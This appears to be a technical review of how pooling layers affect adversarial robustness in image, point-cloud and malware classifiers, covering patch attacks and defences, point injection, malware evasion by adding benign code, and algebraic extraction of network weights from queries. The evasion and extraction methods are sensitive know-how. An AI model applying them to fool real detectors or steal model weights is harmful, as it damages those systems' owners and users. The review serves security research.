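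*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses the gradient only to choose which pixels to try swapping and what colours to give them. It then runs the network on the changed image and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. Without that check, the share of images that withstood the attack was 9 to 29 percentage points higher. One of the specially trained networks kept 75.0% robust accuracy against an older attack that follows the gradient at every step, but only 35.2% against a random search, which ignores gradients. Testing with the gradient attack alone would have made that network look more than twice as robust as it is.

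### Why a patch defeats averaging

A small patch is usually enough to make a network misclassify an image. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of each image's pixels. The network misclassified 99.9% of images from ImageNet, 99.1% from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and 95.5% from CIFAR-10.

ResNet-50 ends with global average pooling and a linear classifier. Both steps are linear, so averaging the features and then scoring them gives the same result as scoring each position of the last feature map and averaging the scores. The separate scores show what each position contributes. On the ten-class subset, the patch raised the share of positions that favoured a wrong class from 15.3% to 56.4%. The other 43.6% still favoured the right class, although the network as a whole was nearly always wrong. Xiang and colleagues found that the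 patch produces extremely large scores for the wrong class, which dominate the average.

Suppose the last feature map has 14×14 = 196 positions and a patch controls 9 of them. At each of the other 187, the true class scores 1 and its strongest rival 0, so the true class leads by 1. If the patch changes the lead at its own positions to $p$, the average lead is

$$\frac{187+9p}{196},$$

which is negative once $p$ falls below about −20.8. If nothing limits the scores, a patch on under 5% of the positions can therefore outweigh all the others. A patch that could only lower its positions to −1 would leave the average at 0.91.

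Global max pooling would be even weaker. The true class's largest score would remain 1, so the attacker would need only one position where the rival class scores more than 1.

### Limiting what a patch can reach

The first step in a defence is to make sure that the patch really does control only a few positions. The receptive field of a position is the part of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50 it is 483×483 pixels, larger than the 224×224 image, so a patch anywhere can influence nearly every position, though its effect is weaker far from the centre of the field. If the receptive fields are $r$ pixels wide and $s$ pixels apart, a patch of width $q$ touches at most

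$$\left\lceil\frac{q+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

of them along each axis. With fields 17 pixels wide and 16 pixels apart, a 32×32 patch touches at most three in each direction. That gives the 9 positions of the example, for a patch on about 2% of the image.

Small receptive fields reduce accuracy because no position covers the whole object. Xiang and colleagues note that a network with 17×17 fields can match AlexNet's top-five accuracy on ImageNet, where a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. That accuracy is respectable but well below that of later networks. Small fields are also not a sufficient defence on their own, because 9 positions can still change which class has the highest average score, so the network needs a safer way to combine the scores.

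**Clipping** limits each position's lead to a range from $-c$ to $c$. A patch that controls $k$ positions can then change the total lead by at most $2kc$. So if the total clipped lead on the unaltered image is above $2kc$, no patch of that size can change the prediction, wherever it is placed. In the example, with $c=1$, the total is 196 and $2kc$ is 18. But if the object fills only 15 positions and the rest have a lead of 0, the total is 15 and the guarantee fails. A patch could cover 9 of those 15 positions and set each lead to −1, which would change the total from 15 to −3.

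**The median** ignores extreme values. An attacker would have to control 98 of the 196 positions, its breakdown point, to move it without limit. But the median also ignores small objects. If the object appears at only 15 positions and the lead is 0 at the others, the median is 0 even without an attack. This is a practical problem, since 59.9% of ResNet-50's positions favoured a wrong class even on unaltered ImageNet images. Averaging can still give the right class if the evidence at the remaining positions is strong enough.

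PatchGuard defends against patches by **masking**. It looks for a group of positions with suspiciously large scores, removes them and makes a prediction from the rest. The attacker needs large scores to outweigh the clean positions, but these make the patch more likely to be masked. In the example, the rival needs a total above 187 to win, an average of about 20.8 across its 9 positions, which makes the patch easy to spot.

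A simplified version shows how this can lead to a proof. Suppose scores can't be negative, and for each class the defence always removes the 3×3 window with the largest total.

1. For a rival class, the removed window has at least as large a total as the window under the patch. What remains is therefore no more than the rival's total on the unaltered image, $T'$.
2. For the true class, the attacker can erase one window and the mask can remove another. If its total on the unaltered image is $T$ and its strongest window has a total of $W$, at least $T-2W$ remains.
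3. The prediction is safe if $T-2W>T'$ for every rival.

In the example, $T=196$, $W=9$ and $T'=0$, so the true class keeps at least 178. PatchGuard itself removes only windows that look abnormal, so it loses less evidence from clean images. It can still remove clean features by mistake, but Xiang and colleagues found that removing a few rarely changes the prediction.

Earlier defences that tried to detect the patch or smooth it away in the image failed against adaptive attacks. PatchGuard's guarantee holds whatever the attack, as long as the patch is no larger than the maximum size the defender assumed.

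### PointNet and its critical points

PointNet, the shape classifier with a global max pool, typically takes one or two thousand points, each given by three coordinates. The same small network computes 1,024 features for each point. The pool keeps the largest value of each feature across all the points, and a classifier uses these 1,024 maxima to recognise the shape. The maxima don't depend on the order of the points, which suits scans because their points have no natural order.

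Points that supply the maximum value for at least one feature are called critical points. Without ties, there can be at most 1,024 of them, and there are usually fewer because one point can supply the maximum for several features. Here is a small example with three points and two features.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 |

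A and B are critical, and C is not. An attacker can use this in several ways:

- **Dropping points.** Removing C changes nothing, but removing A lowers the first maximum to 0.5. An attacker who wants to erase a shape should therefore remove critical points first.
- **Adding points.** A new point with features 2.0 and 0.1 raises the first maximum to 2.0. No added point can lower a maximum.
- **Moving points.** Moving A can lower the first maximum, but no further than 0.5 while C stays in place. Moving C has no effect until one of its features exceeds the current maximum.

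Under max pooling, a single point could in principle set all 1,024 features, whereas average pooling over 2,000 points would give it only a two-thousandth of the weight.

*Robust Pooling Through The Data Mode* (Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2021) compared several pooling rules in PointNet and found that adding random points did far more damage than removing them. When points were removed at random, max pooling held up best until 70% of them were gone. In a test where the network had to label the parts of an object, 5% random outliers cut the overlap between predicted and true parts from 0.83 to 0.42, and 20% cut it to 0.34. An attacker could choose the worst positions for the added points, so an attack would probably do more damage than these random outliers did.

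### Pooling by the most common value

Mukhaimar and colleagues found that replacing the maximum with the median or the mean did not reduce the effect of the outliers. The median can move quite far before it breaks down. If an attacker adds half as many points as the object has, all with high values of some feature, the median of that feature rises to the 75th percentile of the clean values.

Their alternative is the mode, the value around which most points cluster. For each feature, histogram pooling divides the range from about −10 to 10 into 70 bins, counts the points in each bin and uses the fullest bin. A second version uses RANSAC, a method from robust statistics that tries many of the points' own values as candidates and chooses the one with the most other values close to it. They also tested truncated quadratic pooling, an existing method that finds a central value while limiting the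 influence of any distant point.

The table gives classification accuracy on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects. The network received 1,024 points from each object, and the added points formed two background surfaces nearby.

| Pooling rule | No added points | 200 added | 300 added | 400 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 87% | 61% | 59% | 57% |
| Histogram mode | 83% | 78% | 73% | 66% |
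| RANSAC mode | 81% | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Truncated quadratic | 83% | 80% | 75% | 71% |

Max pooling is best on clean objects and worst in every other column. With half as many scattered outliers as object points, histogram pooling reached 70%, RANSAC about 60% and truncated quadratic pooling 40%. Histogram pooling was also about as fast as max pooling. It finished one test in three seconds, while RANSAC and truncated quadratic pooling took minutes.

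The advantage was smaller on real scans. With 400 background points, histogram pooling scored 77% and max pooling 74%. When Mukhaimar and colleagues included all the background points in the scans, max pooling scored 73% and histogram pooling 70%. They note that the mode works only if the outliers don't form a sharper peak than the object does.

An attacker could create such a peak on purpose. Copies of a single point have identical values in all 1,024 features, so they share a bin in each feature. If a feature's fullest bin holds 300 points, 301 copies in another bin are enough to replace it as the mode. That is much harder than changing a maximum with one point, but much easier than the results with random outliers might suggest. The mode can also jump between bins, which may mislead gradient attacks in the same way as k-WTA did, so an evaluation against optimised attacks would have to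 check for this.

In networks that classify graphs, the best pooling rule also depends on the attack. In *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*, Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025) derived robustness bounds for sum, average and max pooling and concluded that none is best in every case.

### When added evidence can't lower a score

Max pooling has an advantage in malware detection because added items can't lower a maximum. Many detectors describe an Android app as a set of text features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Attackers hesitate to remove anything because that might break the malware, but they can add harmless code from other apps. Spammers used the same trick against early filters by adding innocent words to their messages.

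*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that many of these detectors use sum pooling without calling it that. Each feature in the app has a list of weights, and the first layer of an ordinary neural detector adds these lists together. Harmless features can have negative weights, so adding enough of these features cancels the evidence that the app is malicious.

With max pooling, each number in the pooled list is the largest value that any feature of the app produces. If $r(S)$ is the pooled list for an app with features $S$, and the attacker adds features $o$, then

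$$r(S\cup o)=\max\big(r(S),\,r(o)\big)\ge r(S)$$

for every number in the list. But this doesn't yet protect the final score. Suppose the malware gives the pooled values 0.9 and 0.1, and the added code gives 0.2 and 0.8. Together they give 0.9 and 0.8. If the classifier computes $2r_1-2r_2$, the malware score drops from 1.6 to 0.2, although neither pooled value has fallen. The attack succeeds because a higher second value lowers the score.

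A monotone classifier prevents this, because its score never falls when one of its inputs rises. A weighted sum with no negative weights is monotone. With $2r_1+0.5r_2$, for example, the score rises from 1.85 to 2.2. Herzog and colleagues call their combination of max pooling and a monotone classifier MalSets. It is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which one malicious item makes the whole collection malicious.

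They tested it on 224,965 apps from Google Play, training on apps from 2021 and testing on 30 later months, updating the detector each month with 400 newly labelled apps. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each app. The results below are for four versions of the detector that encode features the same way. The F1 score accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, and higher is better. Evasion is the average share of detected malware that the attack made look harmless.

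| Pooling | Classifier | F1 without attack | Evasion, random additions | Evasion, white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Unrestricted | 37.8 | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Max | Unrestricted | 48.1 | 46.9% | 96.5% |
| Sum | Monotone | 36.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Max | Monotone | 38.4 | 0% | 0% |

Max pooling alone halves the success of random additions but barely hinders an attacker who knows the detector. Making the classifier monotone stops both attacks but lowers F1 from 48.1 to 38.4. Harmless features can no longer count in an app's favour, so the detector can't recognise malware that stands out only because it lacks them. With a monotone classifier, sum pooling is as secure as max pooling, because the values it adds in this design can't be negative. Max pooling's remaining advantage is 2.1 points of F1.

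Max pooling also reduces the computation needed for the white-box attack. Only features that supply a maximum somewhere in the pooled list affect the result, as with PointNet's critical points. For a typical app, 67% of the available pieces of harmless code changed none of the maximums, so the attacker could skip them. The attacker can also compute the pooled values of each piece once and reuse them for every app.

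The guarantee covers only additions, and only attackers who want a lower score. Someone who wants a harmless app blocked can still add malicious features to it. The guarantee doesn't carry over to images, where changing a pixel can lower some features while raising others. It doesn't fully protect PointNet either. Adding points can only raise PointNet's pooled features, but the network has many classes, so even with a monotone classifier an attacker could raise a wrong class's score above the right one's.

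## Can pooling switches reveal a network's weights?

A parameter extraction attack recovers a model's weights by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. In a max-pooled network, most of the useful information comes from inputs at which the largest value in a pooling window switches from one position to another. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses these inputs to recover the filters of small image classifiers.

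The attacker can submit any list of real numbers, including lists that aren't valid images, and sees the network's raw class scores, computed in high-precision arithmetic. The attacker also knows the architecture, including the sizes and strides of the filters and pooling windows. Every activation in the network is a ReLU. Class probabilities would be almost as useful as raw scores, because $\log p_i-\log p_j$ equals the difference between the scores of classes $i$ and $j$.

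The goal is a copy whose outputs differ from the original's by at most a tiny $\varepsilon$, which here limits the output error, not the input perturbation. The copy doesn't need identical weights. Multiplying a filter and its bias by 3 and dividing the next layer's weights for that feature map by 3 leaves the network's output unchanged, so no attack can recover a filter's scale.

### How max pooling hides a ReLU

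The method builds on a 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov on fully connected ReLU networks. Along a straight line through the input space, the output $F$ of such a network is made of straight pieces joined at kinks. Each kink is an input where some ReLU turns on or off. The attacker finds a kink by binary search and then measures

$$H(x;\delta)=F(x+\delta)+F(x-\delta)-2F(x)$$

for very small steps $\delta$. On a straight piece $H$ is zero. At a kink, if $\delta$ points to the side where the ReLU is on, $H=g\,(a\cdot\delta)$, where $a$ holds the weights leading into that ReLU and the unknown number $g$ is the effect of its output on the score. Measuring $H$ in many directions gives a set of linear equations for $a$, up to the factor $g$.

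Max pooling can hide the ReLU transitions that this approach relies on. Suppose the smallest entry in the window 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 falls below zero. Its ReLU turns off, but the window still outputs 0.9, so $F$ has no kink there and the attacker learns nothing from the transition. The transition changes the window's output only if the other three entries are negative, and later pooling layers can still hide it. Canales-Martínez and colleagues were therefore too optimistic when they wrote in 2024 that the approach would work on convolutional networks without modification.

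Max pooling also adds kinks to the network's output, because the slope changes whenever a different value in the pooling window becomes the largest. An attacker who mistakes one of these kinks for a ReLU transition will calculate the wrong weights.

### Two kinds of critical point

Chen and colleagues extract information from both complications. Let $w$ be the weights of one filter, $b$ its bias, and $x_i$ the patch of the input under the filter at position $i$.

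A **ReLU-pooling critical point** is an input at which one entry is exactly zero before its ReLU and the other entries in its window are negative, so that

$$w\cdot x_i+b=0 .$$

A **pooling switching point** is an input at which two entries of a window tie for the largest value, and that value is positive:

$$w\cdot x_i+b=w\cdot x_j+b>0 .$$

In both cases the effect must also get through the later layers to the output.

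Switching points are much more common than ReLU-pooling points. Chen and colleagues collected 10,000 critical points from a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling. They found 6,487 switching points and 1,400 ReLU-pooling points in the first layer, and 1,548 switching points and 15 ReLU-pooling points in the second.

### Reading a filter from a tie

At a switch, the network's slope changes from the filter placed at one position to the same filter placed at the other. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the filter's weights written out over the whole input at the two positions, with zeros elsewhere, then

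$$H(x;\delta)=g\,(a_i-a_j)\cdot\delta$$

when $\delta$ points to the side where position $i$ wins.

Chen and colleagues give an example of a 2×2 filter with weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Two neighbouring positions overlap by one column, so together they cover a 2×3 block of pixels.

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, top row | 6 | 7 | −1 |
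| Pixels, bottom row | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Change of slope, top row | $1g$ | $(2-1)g=1g$ | $-2g$ |
| Change of slope, bottom row | $3g$ | $(4-3)g=1g$ | $-4g$ |

The two positions tie at 19. The outer columns of the slope change already contain all four weights, multiplied by $g$ on the left and $-g$ on the right. The bias doesn't appear, because it adds the same constant to both entries.

In principle, then, one switch is enough to reveal this filter up to scale. In practice Chen and colleagues use the slope change mainly to find out which two positions have tied. They get the weights from the tie itself, which they can write as

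$$w\cdot(x_i-x_j)=0 .$$

In the example, this equation is $-w_1+8w_2-5w_3+0w_4=0$, which the true weights satisfy because $-1+16-15=0$. Each switching point gives another such equation. They collect slightly more equations than the filter has weights and solve them together.

Solving the tie equations is more accurate than measuring slopes because it involves fewer unknowns. Measuring a slope means estimating one number for every value in the layer's input, 1,024 for a 32×32 image, and most of the true values are zero. The tie equations for a 5×5 filter on one channel have only 25 unknowns. All positions share the filter, so switches anywhere in the feature map contribute to the same set of equations.

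Both $w$ and $-w$ satisfy the equations. To choose between them, the attacker calculates the other entries of a tied window. The tied entries are the largest in the window if the sign is correct and the smallest if it is wrong.

### Why one ReLU-pooling point is still needed

The bias affects whether the tied entries are positive, and so whether the switch is visible, but it cancels from every tie equation. No number of ties can therefore determine it. At a ReLU-pooling critical point it doesn't cancel, and once $w$ is known,

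$$b=-w\cdot x_i .$$

For example, if the weighted sum is 5 at the point where the ReLU turns on, the bias is −5. One such point per filter is enough, because the whole feature map shares the same bias.

Deep in a network, it can be hard to find even one input where a ReLU turns on or off. In that case, Chen and colleagues use the recovered weights to look for an input where one entry is close to zero, the others in its window are well below zero, and as many entries as possible in other windows are positive. The search assumes a small bias, which is common when inputs are normalised. If a ReLU never turns off on any input the search reaches, they have to recover its bias from kinks in deeper layers, but they can still get the weights from the pooling switching points.

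The attack works through the network one layer at a time. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the second layer the same way. The pattern of non-zero values in the slope change helps identify each new kink. One filter-sized patch suggests a ReLU-pooling point, two patches suggest a switch, and a wider spread suggests a fully connected layer.

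### What the attack recovered

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained on random data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their main target was LeNet-5, an early digit classifier, modernised with ReLUs and max pooling. Here, "convolutional block" means all the convolutional and pooling layers before the first fully connected layer.

| Network | Part recovered | Queries | Largest error in a parameter |
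|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, random data | Convolutional block | $2^{9.98}$ (about 1,000) | $2^{-47.52}$ |
| Two convolutional layers, MNIST | Convolutional block | $2^{15.06}$ (34,000) | $2^{-34.65}$ |
| Three convolutional layers, MNIST | Convolutional block | $2^{16.90}$ (122,000) | $2^{-31.15}$ |
| Two convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | Convolutional block | $2^{18.37}$ (339,000) | $2^{-36.19}$ |
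| LeNet-5, MNIST | Convolutional block | $2^{27.29}$ (164 million) | $2^{-27.31}$ |
| Reduced LeNet-5, MNIST | Whole network | $2^{27.65}$ (211 million) | $2^{-27.14}$ |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Convolutional block and 93.33% of the next layer's weights | $2^{27.31}$ (166 million) | $2^{-26.03}$ |

An error of $2^{-27.31}$ is about six billionths. The convolutional block of LeNet-5 has 2,572 parameters, so the attack used roughly 64,000 queries per parameter. The 93.33% matches 112 of the next layer's 120 units. Chen and colleagues attribute the missing weights to ReLUs that stayed on or stayed off for every input they tried.

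The errors grow only moderately with depth. In the reduced LeNet-5, the bound on the output error rose from $2^{-27.86}$ after the first layer to $2^{-22.21}$ after the last, a factor of about 50 over four layers.

These networks are very small. The network that Chen and colleagues recovered completely has about 10,800 parameters, and the full LeNet-5 has 61,706, whereas ImageNet networks such as ResNet-50 have millions. Chen and colleagues argue that shallow networks are still used on wearable devices and in other settings with little computing power. That is a fair reason to study them, but it doesn't show that the attack will work on larger networks.

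Precision may be the larger obstacle in practice. The attacker has to place an input almost exactly on a tie and then measure tiny changes around it. An ordinary image file allows only 256 levels per colour value, which is far too coarse for this. A service that accepts only such files would therefore block the attack as described.

### Other attacks need less access

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) worked on max pooling at the same time. In *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, they treat it as an extension of the ReLU, which is possible because a maximum can be written exactly with ReLUs. They too find that a switch exposes the difference between two shifted copies of a filter, and they use the shift to reconstruct the filter. To make the attack more efficient, they identify each kink's layer from the part of the image that the kink depends on. The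 attack also needs numerical outputs, and they tested it on a compact relative of VGG trained on CIFAR-10.

Hiding the scores doesn't prevent extraction. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, recovered LeNet-5's convolutional block from predicted labels alone. They look for inputs where two classes tie for the highest score and a kink also occurs. The boundary between the two classes bends there, and the bend provides the information that the slope change provides when scores are visible. The attack took $2^{30.96}$ queries (about 2.1 billion), nearly 13 times as many as with raw scores. But it was faster, at 12.65 hours against 42.11, and its largest parameter error was smaller.

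Average pooling doesn't prevent extraction either. It is linear, so it adds no kinks and doesn't discard a ReLU's output when a neighbour's is larger. This makes the older method easier to apply. Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, recovered an average-pooled LeNet-5 from labels alone, with a worst-case relative error of $2^{-17.75}$, or about 0.0005%. Tang, Lv, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe another label-only attack on average-pooled networks of known architecture.

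The attack on average pooling took $2^{32.34}$ queries and 191 hours for the second convolutional layer alone, more than the label-only attack on max pooling needed for both layers. But the two attacks process their data differently, so the gap may have little to do with pooling, and these figures don't show which pooling rule is harder to extract.

Keeping the architecture secret may not protect a network much. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, infer the architecture from the same slope changes. A ReLU-pooling point affects a square block of inputs the size of the filter, so a 5×5 block means a 5×5 filter. The distances between blocks give the stride, and blocks cut off at the edge of the image show that the layer uses padding. A switch shows that the layer uses max pooling, while average pooling spreads each filter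 weight over an area the size of the pooling window. The researchers report recovering the architecture of every network they tested, both from numerical outputs and from labels alone. Their attack still requires 64-bit arithmetic and the freedom to submit any input.

### What a copy adds for an attacker

An attacker can run PGD on the copy and send only the finished images to the target. Ordinary transfer attacks do this with a substitute network, but many of their examples fail because the substitute makes somewhat different mistakes from the target. A nearly exact copy avoids this. If every class score of the copy is within $\varepsilon$ of the target's, any image for which the copy scores a wrong class more than $2\varepsilon$ above every other class also fools the target. For the reduced LeNet-5, $\varepsilon$ is at most $2^{-22.06}$, so a lead of 0.0000005 is enough.

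An attacker can also use a partial copy of the network. The attack by Sabour and colleagues makes one image's internal features match another's at a chosen layer, and needs only the layers up to that point. An attacker who has the convolutional block could therefore target its last pooling layer without knowing the classifier that follows.

Extraction takes far more queries than an attacker needs to fool a network on a few images. By NIST's figure, a black-box attack typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries, so the 164 million used to extract LeNet-5's convolutional block would be enough for at least 164,000 such attacks. Extraction makes more sense for an attacker who wants to avoid suspicious queries later, or who needs gradients over many images to train a patch. A white-box test already gives the attacker the weights, so extraction doesn't make a network less robust than that test has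 shown.

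## Do average pooling or better downsampling help?

Average pooling uses every value in its window, so an attacker cannot change which one is selected, as they can with max pooling. It can replace max pooling without adding any weights. A 2×2 mean is half as sensitive as a maximum to L2 perturbations, but the two are equally sensitive to L∞ perturbations, which most tests of trained networks use. If average pooling does better in those tests, the reason must be something that worst-case bounds leave out, such as how the filters around the pooling layer adapt to it during training.

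### Which layers let the attack through?

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Zheng, Lee and colleagues measured how much each layer of an MNIST classifier contributes to the classifier's mistakes. The network has four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with max pooling after the second and fourth convolutions. For each layer, they trained a generator, a separate network that turns the layer's output back into a realistic digit while keeping the information the classifier uses.

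Suppose an attack makes the classifier read a 0 as a 6. If the classifier still reads the digit generated from the second layer as a 0, the attack has not yet done its damage at that point. Zheng and colleagues attacked the test images with 40 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 0.3. For each layer $i$ they recorded $\mathrm{Acc}_i$, the share of generated digits that the classifier labels correctly. The layer's vulnerability is the drop from the layer before it:

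$$\mathrm{Vul}_i=\mathrm{Acc}_{i-1}-\mathrm{Acc}_i,\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_0=100\%.$$

| Layer | Accuracy, ordinary training | Drop | Accuracy, adversarial training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 52.6% | 47.4 | 95.1% | 4.9 |
| Convolution 2, with max pooling | 26.3% | 26.3 | 94.0% | 1.1 |
| Convolution 3 | 21.6% | 4.7 | 93.9% | 0.1 |
| Convolution 4, with max pooling | 9.9% | 11.7 | 92.6% | 1.3 |
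| Fully connected 1 | 4.3% | 5.6 | 90.1% | 2.5 |
| Fully connected 2 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 90.0% | 0.1 |
| Fully connected 3 | 3.5% | −0.5 | 89.5% | 0.5 |

In the ordinary network, almost half of the damage appears after the first convolution, before any pooling. The two layers with max pooling account for another 38 points. Zheng and colleagues blame lost information, because 2×2 max pooling discards three of every four values. But each of these layers also contains a convolution, and the method can't separate its effect from that of pooling. In the adversarially trained network, the layers with pooling account for only 2.4 of the 10.5 points lost.

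They also compared the winners for each original image with those for its PGD version. The attack changed 40.9% of the winners in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. Small margins therefore seem common, at least on MNIST with a budget of nearly a third of the range from black to white.

Some of these switches are probably meaningless, because much of an MNIST image is uniformly black and a convolution gives the same value everywhere in a uniform area. All four entries of a pooling window there tie, so a tiny change can alter which one is the maximum. Zheng and colleagues don't say how they counted ties, or how many switches random noise of the same size would cause. A switch also doesn't make the pooled value jump, so these rates can't show how much of the damage the switches caused.

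### Average pooling after adversarial training

Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the pooling layers and retraining. They used a fast form of adversarial training and the TRADES loss, which balances accuracy on clean images against keeping the same answer under attack. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and eight brightness levels on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy.

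| Network | Pooling | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 20 (CIFAR-10) | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Max | 95.62% | 89.33% | 81.98% |
| MNIST network | Average | 95.72% | 91.56% | 87.48% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Max | 50.46% | 46.97% | 45.69% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Average | 51.64% | 48.25% | 47.09% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Max | 57.63% | 53.08% | 51.65% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Average | 59.92% | 54.68% | 52.59% |

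Average pooling does better in every comparison. On MNIST its lead grows from 0.1 points under FGSM to 5.5 under the longest attack, so testing with FGSM alone would have missed nearly all of the difference. Both MNIST networks lost several points when the attack was lengthened from 40 to 100 steps, and they might lose more under an even longer one.

The CIFAR-10 results are less convincing. The lead is between 0.9 and 2.3 points, and Zheng and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor the accuracy on clean images. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the random start to training adds more variation. A standard WideResNet has no max pooling, only global average pooling just before the classifier, so the max-pooled version was probably the modified one, with global max pooling at the end.

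### The size of the map before the last pooling layer

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, studied that last pooling layer. Let $\Delta$ be the change that a perturbation makes to the final $H\times W$ feature map. They assume that the perturbation is random and that the entries of $\Delta$ are independent, average out to zero and lie between $a$ and $b$. For any threshold $\gamma$,

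$$P\big(|\text{change in mean}|\ge\gamma\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{2HW\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\Big),$$

$$P\big(|\text{change in max}|\ge\gamma\big)\le \frac{b-a}{\gamma}\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(2HW)} .$$

The bound for the mean shrinks as the map grows, while the bound for the maximum rises. With $b-a=1$ and $\gamma=0.25$, the bound for the mean falls from 0.27 on a 4×4 map to 0.0007 on an 8×8 map. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger maps help average pooling but not max pooling.

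The bound for the maximum can't support this. Since the changes average out to zero, $a$ and $b$ lie on either side of zero and no entry can change by more than $b-a$. Only thresholds up to $b-a$ matter, and for these the right-hand side is above 1 whenever the map has four or more entries, so the bound on the probability holds trivially. The bound also doesn't depend on the margin between the largest entry and the rest. When that margin is large enough, the maximum changes only as much as that entry does, however large the map is.

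The bound for the mean is useful for noise but not for attacks, because an attacker can push all the entries the same way and move the mean as far as they move. Xu and colleagues accept that the independence assumption is hard to meet in practice. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) tested random Gaussian noise, which does fit the assumption, on photographs of cats and dogs. A ResNet-101 variant with average pooling near its input scored 56.3% on noisy images, compared with 51.0% for max pooling, although max pooling was half a point better on clean images.

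Xu and colleagues then tested the idea on adversarially trained ResNet18 networks. They varied the size of the final map by changing the convolution strides, and used 20 steps of PGD with a budget of eight levels on CIFAR-10.

| Final map | Average: clean | Average: PGD | Max: clean | Max: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 78.53% | 49.05% | 79.36% | 47.30% |
| 4×4 (standard) | 82.56% | 53.50% | 81.49% | 53.29% |
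| 8×8 | 84.13% | 55.37% | 81.12% | 52.87% |
| 16×16 | 82.65% | 54.96% | 78.59% | 50.17% |

In the standard network, the choice of pooling rule hardly matters. Average pooling does better under attack on larger maps, but the max-pooled networks are also less accurate on clean images at those sizes. With 8×8 maps, about 66% of the images that the average-pooled network classifies correctly are still classified correctly under attack, compared with 65% for the max-pooled network, so nearly all of the gap in accuracy under attack comes from the max-pooled network's lower clean accuracy. With 16×16 maps, the figures are 66% and 64%.

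On ImageNette, ten classes of ImageNet photographs at 128×128 pixels, average pooling led by 6.0 points with ResNet18 and 6.5 with VGG19. Its clean accuracy was again higher, by 3.4 and 8.2 points. With one set of strides, adversarial training failed altogether on the max-pooled networks. Networks with global max pooling may simply be harder to train, because each feature map passes a gradient back through only one position.

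Shrinking the feature maps less has firmer support than changing the pooling rule. With average pooling at the end, going from 4×4 to 8×8 maps raised ResNet18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.71% to 51.24%. Xu and colleagues found gains of 0.7 to 1.7 points with seven methods of adversarial training, all statistically significant over five runs. In VGG16, which has max pooling between its convolutions, reducing two strides from 2 to 1 raised accuracy under PGD from 43.28% to 48.61%, far more than Zheng and colleagues gained on VGG16 by changing the pooling rule. Shrinking the maps less takes more computation, since every later layer has larger maps to process.

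Xu and colleagues also tried an attack that moves the pooled values as far as possible without using the loss. In their test, it was much less effective than PGD, which attacks the loss. After 50 steps with the same budget, the standard network still classified 74.5% of images correctly under the pooling attack, compared with 53.4% under PGD. SPM differs from this pooling attack because it copies the pooled values of a chosen image.

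### A result in favour of max pooling

Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022), in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, asked what a network loses when strided convolutions and ReLUs replace max pooling. Pairwise comparisons reproduce a maximum exactly, but a network with too few layers for them has to approximate it. They studied approximations that add up weighted maxima of smaller groups of entries. For $d$ entries between 0 and 1, the worst-case error can be as small as $1/2^d$, but the number of groups needed grows exponentially with $d$. A version that uses fewer groups, only those that leave out one entry, has an error of $1/(2d)$, or 0.125 for a 2×2 window. The errors matter most when the values in a window differ widely.

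They suspected that max pooling would also be more robust, because an attacker can change its output only through the largest entry. To test this, they took a small residual network with four max pooling layers and made three versions without those layers. They trained each version three times on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with FGSM.

| Downsampling | Parameters | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
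| Max pooling | 4.7 million | 94.5% | 90.0% | 62.0% |
| Convolution over the same windows | 10.2 million | 93.4% | 88.7% | 62.7% |
| Convolution over a single position | 5.3 million | 87.5% | 82.0% | 49.6% |
| Stride moved into the preceding convolution | 4.9 million | 89.2% | 83.9% | 54.9% |

Max pooling clearly beats the two smaller replacements, and the larger one needs more than twice as many parameters to match it. But the smaller two start from much lower clean accuracy. The single-position convolution is an especially poor substitute because, with a stride of 2, it reads only one entry in four, regardless of their values.

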